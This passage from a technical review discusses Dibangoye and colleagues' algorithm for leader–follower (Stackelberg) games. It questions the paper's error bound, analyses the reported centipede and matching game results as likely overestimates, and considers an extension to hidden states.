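- The leader's value changes little as long as the follower's best response stays the same. At $x = 0.4$ she prefers waiting by 0.2, so small errors in $x$ do no harm, and the leader still gets 2.6.
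- The value can jump up at the limit of a sequence of credible sets but cannot jump down. If a response is best for the follower all along the sequence, it is still among her best responses at the limit, and the tie-breaking rule lets the leader benefit from it. A best commitment therefore exists even though the value is not continuous.
- The recursion does not depend on continuity.

The error bound for the algorithm is in more trouble. Let $\sigma$ be the largest distance from any credible set to the nearest sampled one, and $m$ the largest one-step reward in size. Dibangoye and colleagues state that the leader loses at most

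$$\frac{2m\sigma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\bigl[1 + \ell\gamma^{\ell+1} - (\ell+1)\gamma^\ell\bigr]$$

compared with the optimum. For the four-step centipede game with almost no discounting, this is about $80\sigma$, or 0.53 if $\sigma$ is 0.0067. The proof moves from a credible set to its nearest sampled neighbour without checking that the follower would still respond in the same way. If the algorithm valued the set for $x = 0.33$ by its neighbour at $x = 1/3$, it would expect 2.67 and get 0. The mixed-integer program may avoid this particular mistake, since it checks the follower's preferences exactly at the sets it has sampled, but the general bound remains unproved.

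Other models rule out the jump by assumption. In *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025), the players choose from a continuous range of controls, and their costs are strictly convex in them. The follower therefore has a single best response that changes continuously with the leader's strategy, which is not the case for a follower with finitely many actions.

### What the experiments show

Dibangoye and colleagues tested two versions of their algorithm, one for leaders with a memory and one for leaders whose rules depend only on the state. They compared these with stage-by-stage backward induction, with a method that assumes a myopic follower, and with two exact methods that list all deterministic policies. The last column holds for both backward induction and the myopic method:

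| Game | Steps | Leader with memory | State only | Stage by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Centipede | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Centipede | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Centipede | 6 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 1 |
| Centipede | 8 | 7 | 6.67 | 1 |
| Centipede | 10 | 9 | 8.67 | 1 |
| Matching | 2 | −1000 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Matching | 3 | 0 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Matching | 6 | 0 | −2000 | −2000 |
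| Matching | 15 | 0 | −5000 | −5000 |

The matching game in these tests is a repeating version of Conitzer's example. In this model the players see the state but not each other's actions, so some states reveal what the follower did. With two steps, even a leader with memory loses 1000. With three or more steps, a leader with memory avoids the loss, while a leader without memory loses another 1000 every three steps.

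The centipede results support planning over credible sets, but they are not evidence that memory helps. Suppose the rewards continue their pattern, with (5, 3) for taking at the fifth step, (4, 6) at the sixth and so on, and both players get $\ell - 1$ if nobody takes. The leader's optimal value at horizon $\ell$ is then $\ell - 1$ for odd $\ell \geq 3$ and $\ell - 4/3$ for even $\ell \geq 4$. These formulas match the state-only results at every horizon from 3 to 10.

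Memory cannot help the leader in this game, because only one history leads to each state where a player still has to move. The higher values of 7 and 9 are therefore probably overestimates. Sampling can cause such overestimates, since a bad commitment looks good when the credible set lacks the follower's best reply. Dibangoye and colleagues report a similar problem in the patrolling game, where adding samples led the version with memory to overestimate the value of the leader's policies.

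All methods that finished gave the same values in the cooperative and adversarial games. In this comparison's version of the tiger problem, the players can see the tiger, so they open the right door every time and earn 20 per step. That gives 120 over six steps, compared with 10.38 when they have to listen for the tiger. Planning with a memory took much longer to reach the same answers. Six steps of the broadcast game took 209 seconds with a memory, 0.6 seconds with rules based on the state, and less than 0.1 seconds with the myopic method.

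The exact methods got no further than two steps in the centipede game and one step in the matching game. They have to list policies that cover every conceivable history, and each player has $2^{585}$ such policies in the four-step matching game. This makes them weak baselines for the centipede game, where each player has only a handful of choices. Letchford's algorithm for turn-based games would solve the ten-step version exactly in about a thousand elementary operations, but the comparison did not include it.

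### When the state is hidden

Dibangoye and colleagues assume that both players see the state at every step, and name partial observation as a direction for future work. Much of their construction would carry over. Occupancy states can include private observations, as they do in the hidden tiger problems, one can still read off the leader's reward at the follower's best final outcome, and the recursion does not depend on the state being visible.

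The pruning rule does use it. With hidden states, the future also depends on what each player has observed and can infer about the other, so equal beliefs are no longer enough to justify pruning. An extension would have to compare distributions over private histories, and far fewer of these will match.

*A Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Stackelberg Differential Game with Poisson Jumps* (2026) studies leader-follower games in continuous-time linear systems, where each player cares about the mean and variance of an outcome. Filtering replaces the hidden state with an estimate, which turns the leader's and the follower's problems into two separate problems with full observation. This separation relies on the linear structure, which a POSG with finitely many states and actions generally lacks.
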